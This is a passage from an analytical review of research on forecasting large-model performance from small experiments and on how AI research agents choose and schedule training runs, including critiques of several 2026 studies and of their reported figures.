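On the HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande tests, decision accuracy also had a plateau. Small experiments were uninformative up to a certain amount of compute, and beyond it decision accuracy rose steadily. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished runs of the target models gave useful predictions. ARC Easy, a school science test, was predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs used.

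If every small model scores at chance on a task, their ranking on that task is random. A ranking by average score can be worse than random, because it may consistently favour the wrong candidate. Suppose corpus Y contains more code than corpus X. Small models trained on either corpus score zero on a coding test, and X leads by 1 point on each of nine other tests, so X leads by 0.9 points on average. At full size, the coding scores are 30 for Y and 10 for X. If X keeps its lead on the other tests, Y is ahead by 1.1 points on average. Repeating the small runs with more random seeds would make the developer more confident in the wrong corpus.

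A finer score can sometimes reveal the difference between designs earlier, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. Magnusson and colleagues replaced the small models' accuracy with the average probability they gave to the correct answer. On two coding tests, decision accuracy rose from little better than guessing to about 80%. On five benchmarks, including MMLU, decision accuracy exceeded 80% with 0.01% of the target compute.

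On two maths tests, small models could predict the ranking of the large ones only if both were scored by the probability of the correct answer. This may be because the large models, at 1 billion parameters, solve so few maths problems that their accuracy ranking is mostly noise. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether small models can predict the ranking of models large enough to do maths well.

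### Following an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution, given the tokens before it. A model that always fails a problem may still assign high probability to most of the expert's steps.

Ten measures of agreement or confidence, each combined with eight ways of weighting the tokens, gave 80 proxy metrics. The best one on the 25 DataDecide corpora was the share of tokens in the expert's worked answers that were among the model's five most likely predictions, with extra weight on common tokens. The expert was another language model, Llama-3.3-70B.

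With models of 4 million parameters, this metric reached a decision accuracy above 85% at about 0.001% of the target compute. Ranking by the small models' test scores needed more than 10% of the target compute to match that accuracy, about 10,000 times as much. Under the same normal assumption, a decision accuracy of 85% means that the chosen corpus has 89% of the best corpus's lead.

The comparison probably makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because Patel and colleagues chose the metric from the 80 after seeing the results. They did hold out tests and some of the models in a different experiment, which ranked 18 existing models on reasoning tests. The best single metric had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with true performance, compared with 0.36 for loss on generic text. A weighted combination of all 80 metrics reached 0.81.

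They also forecast the later part of a single training run, which is closer to what a scheduler does. They predicted a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, using its first 80,000 steps. The proxy forecast had a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. It was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, so its advantage comes partly from avoiding the largest misses.

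Corpus selection for hard reasoning tasks is untested because nobody has trained a comparable set of models for them. The method also requires someone to supply a solution. If an ability depends on a step to which small models assign low probability whatever their training data, the proxy would be flat too.

### One short run per idea

An AI research agent is a language model that writes experimental code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next. Autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is one of the simplest. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single agent that reads a plan, edits a training file, trains a model for a fixed time and keeps or discards the change. The standard run takes five minutes on one GPU. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of held-out text, so lower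 is better.

Autoresearch gives every candidate one increment of training, five minutes. It has no surrogate model and doesn't extend promising runs. It retries a rejected change only if the agent happens to propose it again. A change that starts slowly but would win after an hour will fail the five-minute test. Noise can also cause mistakes, because a lucky score sets a standard that later improvements may not beat.

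This simple rule does surprisingly well. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent used the same language model, had 100 experiments per task, and tried every task three times. Autoresearch achieved an average normalised improvement of 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best agent, which searches a branching tree of experiments in four stages.

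Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes often helped, and it tended to stall on tasks where most changes failed. This stall is a plateau in the search over designs rather than in a training run. Several changes may have to be combined before the score improves, but autoresearch discards each one because it doesn't help alone. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts out greedy and explores several branches once progress stalls. It outperformed the other six agents, though the team had designed it after studying how those six behaved.

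An improvement found in a five-minute run may not carry over to a larger model. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) argue in *AutoResearch-RL* that when runs have equal time limits, a difference in score reflects a real difference in capability. That holds only for models trained for five minutes on the hardware they used, and they didn't test the winning changes on larger models. In the optimizer comparison by Wen and colleagues, speedups carried over to larger models but shrank.

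### Aborting a run on a forecast

AutoResearch-RL adds a forecast to the five-minute run, along with reinforcement learning for the agent. Every 30 seconds, it fits a power law to the loss so far:

L(t) = a·t^(−b) + c, with a, b and c all at least zero.

One design extends a run's learning curve to the end of the run and compares the forecast with a threshold. The threshold is the best score on record plus α times the standard deviation of past final scores. If the forecast is worse than the threshold with high confidence, the scheduler aborts the run.

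Suppose the best score is 2.70, the standard deviation is 0.05 and α is 2, so the threshold is 2.80. A new run would stay at 3.20 for three minutes, then fall to 2.60 in the fourth. While the curve is flat, the fitted power law is also flat, so the forecast final score is 3.20, 0.40 above the threshold, and the rule aborts a run that would have set a record. Like the formula in Deep Power Laws, the fitted power law can't represent a plateau followed by a faster fall.

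Jain and colleagues say a statistical test limits the chance of aborting a good run to about 5%. The test assumes the improvements still to come are roughly normally distributed, and a late jump would violate that assumption. The design also penalises the agent for aborted runs, so the agent would learn to propose fewer changes whose gains come in a late jump.

Complete plateaus are probably rare in this setting, since the score is total loss on ordinary web text. Learning-rate decay might be a more common problem. When the learning rate falls near the end of a run, the loss often drops faster than before, so a power law fitted earlier would overestimate the final loss. A generous α would allow for this drop but save less compute.

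The evidence that AutoResearch-RL works is weak. After one night, it had a score of 2.681, compared with 2.734 for an agent without reinforcement learning and 2.791 for random search. The paper reports one number per method, with no repeated runs or error bars. The two agents also used different language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

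The figures for time saved are inconsistent. The paper reports that the rule aborted 54.3% of runs after an average of 37.6% of their time. Under the paper's own formula, that should allow 1 / (1 − 0.543 × 0.624) = 1.51 times as many experiments, but the reported figure is 1.35. The results table lists 101 experiments, only 9% more than random search and 15% more than the other agent, while the abstract gives about 300 overnight experiments.

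The paper's main reward formula also has the wrong sign and would penalise improvements. The bonus meant to encourage new ideas is largest for changes that closely resemble old ones. Jain and colleagues say they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 by adding small trainable matrices to its attention layers, which requires access to weights that Anthropic doesn't publish. The paper is useful as a clear description of a stopping rule, but its results shouldn't count for much.

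### Judging candidates before running them

Research agents can propose changes much faster than they can test them. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) therefore had an agent write 15 candidates at each step and run only the winner of a knockout tournament. A language model judged each pair using the candidates' code and the scores of earlier experiments. It only picked the better candidate, because language models had proved unreliable at predicting actual scores.

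In a second version, the judge could first run pilot experiments of up to five minutes. Foster and colleagues tested both versions on 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task on one GPU. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst agent on the benchmark and 1 to the best published result. For comparison, they ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the best, without counting the extra compute against the agent.

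| How the agent chose what to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.711 |
| Judgement after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best validation score | 0.748 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best hidden test score | 0.759 |

The judge with pilots achieved 70% of the gain available from running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score. Both versions reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24, including the time spent on pilots in the version that used them.

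The gains are barely statistically significant. A random run with either judge beat a random run without one about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start at 50.7% and 50.2%. Running every candidate is also not a true upper limit, because choosing the best immediate score at each step would still reject a change that improves the score only after further work.

In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of past candidates, Foster and colleagues counted a candidate as better if it, or anything the agent later built on it, reached a higher score. This label captures some of the candidate's option value, but it is biased towards early leaders because the agent that produced the data had spent more time developing them.

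Longer pilots helped only a little. The judge picked the better candidate 78.5% of the time with five-minute pilots, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Without pilots, three leading language models scored between 64.7% and 67.4%. The test excluded near-ties, which would have lowered all these figures.

A shortened pilot is informative only if it keeps the parts of the design that make the full version succeed. Pilots on the full dataset predicted the winner better than pilots on a sample of it. Predictions also became much less accurate when the judge removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training examples.

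Yu and colleagues' PrimeScientist divides its effort among competing research plans. It gives each branch of plans a value Q, the average score of the experiments in it, and chooses among tested branches with probability proportional to Q^α. Here α is 1 divided by the share of the budget remaining, capped at 10, so the agent explores more early on, when it still has time to use what it learns. With two branches valued at 0.8 and 0.6, the agent chooses the better one 57% of the time at the start, 64% when half the budget is left and 95% when a tenth is left.

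PrimeScientist stops developing a plan that scores more than 0.05 below the average of its parent's branch. It would therefore normally drop an idea after a first change that lowers the score, even if a second change would make the idea work.

On 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average and autoresearch scored 0.702. PrimeScientist made 13.3 attempts per task, compared with 27 for autoresearch. These results come from one search per task, and a single task accounts for much of the gain. In another comparison, with three searches for each of six programming tasks, the average scores were practically equal at 0.4363 and 0.4359, and PrimeScientist made 21.6 attempts, compared with 28.4 for autoresearch.

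Fewer attempts may not mean less computing. The two systems had equal token budgets, and PrimeScientist used some of its tokens for planning. Yu and colleagues didn't match running time or GPU-hours, which account for most of the expense when each attempt trains a large model.

### Training candidates that have already lost

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an agent's GPU time its answer needed. Its simulated GPUs replay recorded training runs at the original speed and return the original results, so researchers can test many agents without training anything. The right answer to each task is known in advance.

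In one task, the agent had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer qualified if it trained no more than 25% longer than the baseline and had a loss at least 0.005 lower at step 1,000. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight of the nine couldn't qualify. An agent that scheduled carefully would stop those eight and finish in 4 hours on four GPUs. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 instead completed all 50 available training runs, which took 19 hours. Its answer was right and its GPUs were busy 93% of the time. The tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

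That behaviour was typical, as agents trained everything to the end in nine of 12 attempts at the task. Across all nine tasks in the benchmark and eight language models, 52% of GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the other 26%.

Telling agents to keep every GPU busy reduced the time GPUs sat idle while jobs were waiting. But the share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26% in the two models that received this instruction. Giving them a job scheduler had a similar effect.

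A program that made the agent plan first did help. For each candidate, the agent had to list the result that could rule it out with the least effort. The program then ran those checks early and stopped work that was no longer needed. Across five models, this removed 82% of the excess time. Pakhomov and colleagues had tuned the program on the same nine tasks, so it may do less well on others.

Even with this program, agents often failed to plan an early stop. In one task, agents had 49 training runs to compare three optimizers, and could stop after 24 if they planned interim checks. Opus included interim checks in 15 of 16 plans and Sonnet in 12 of 16, but Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, never did. Analyzing the results only once, at the end, is statistically acceptable, but here it roughly doubled the time to an answer.

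These percentages don't estimate how much compute research agents waste in general. The benchmark includes only tasks on which agents had wasted time in earlier tests, and another 12 designs were dropped because they showed too little waste.

Stopping early was also unusually safe in these tasks. The instructions specified the rule for choosing a winner, so a candidate that failed it could not win, however its curve changed later. In an open-ended search, an agent would have to judge whether a poor score at step 1,000 is enough to reject a candidate. ComputeWise shows that agents often ignore conclusive evidence, but it doesn't test how they handle evidence that a later jump could overturn.

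### Does better allocation ease a compute bottleneck?

These results matter for forecasts of AI progress if compute for experiments limits AI research. Foster and colleagues argue that it does, at least for agents, because an agent can write far more candidates than it has the compute to train. Better choices would then have about the same effect as more GPUs. The judges built by Foster and colleagues cut the time to a given score by a factor of about 1.6. On the ComputeWise tasks, eliminating all waste would nearly double the useful work per GPU-hour.

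If Patel and colleagues' result holds up, compute hardly limits the choice of training data, because testing 25 corpora on 4-million-parameter models takes about 0.04% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run.

One reason for scepticism is that the remaining gains are limited. If a laboratory's compute for experiments doubles every year, a 1.6-fold gain equals about eight months of that growth, and removing all the waste in ComputeWise would equal about 11 months. Both are one-off gains, because waste can't fall below zero. Running all 15 candidates without counting the compute used raised the score of Foster and colleagues' agent only from 0.684 to 0.748, so even perfect immediate choices wouldn't have transformed its results, though better candidates might have.

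The effect on a whole laboratory also depends on how much of its compute goes to experiments rather than to final training runs and serving customers. Making experiments 1.6 times as efficient frees 19% of the laboratory's compute if they use half of the total, and 7.5% if they use a fifth. The laboratory would probably use the freed compute for more experiments, but those may have lower returns than the ones it chose to run first.

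Scale is the harder problem, because small models and short runs can replace full-scale training only when they reveal the differences between designs. If the most valuable improvements appear only in large models, developers still have to train large models to find them, and more efficient screening could even discard those improvements sooner. DataDecide can count such mistakes up to 1 billion parameters because it also trained full-size models on the corpora that did worse in small experiments. The agent experiments measure how quickly a search reaches a good score, not how many rejected designs would have won at a larger scale.
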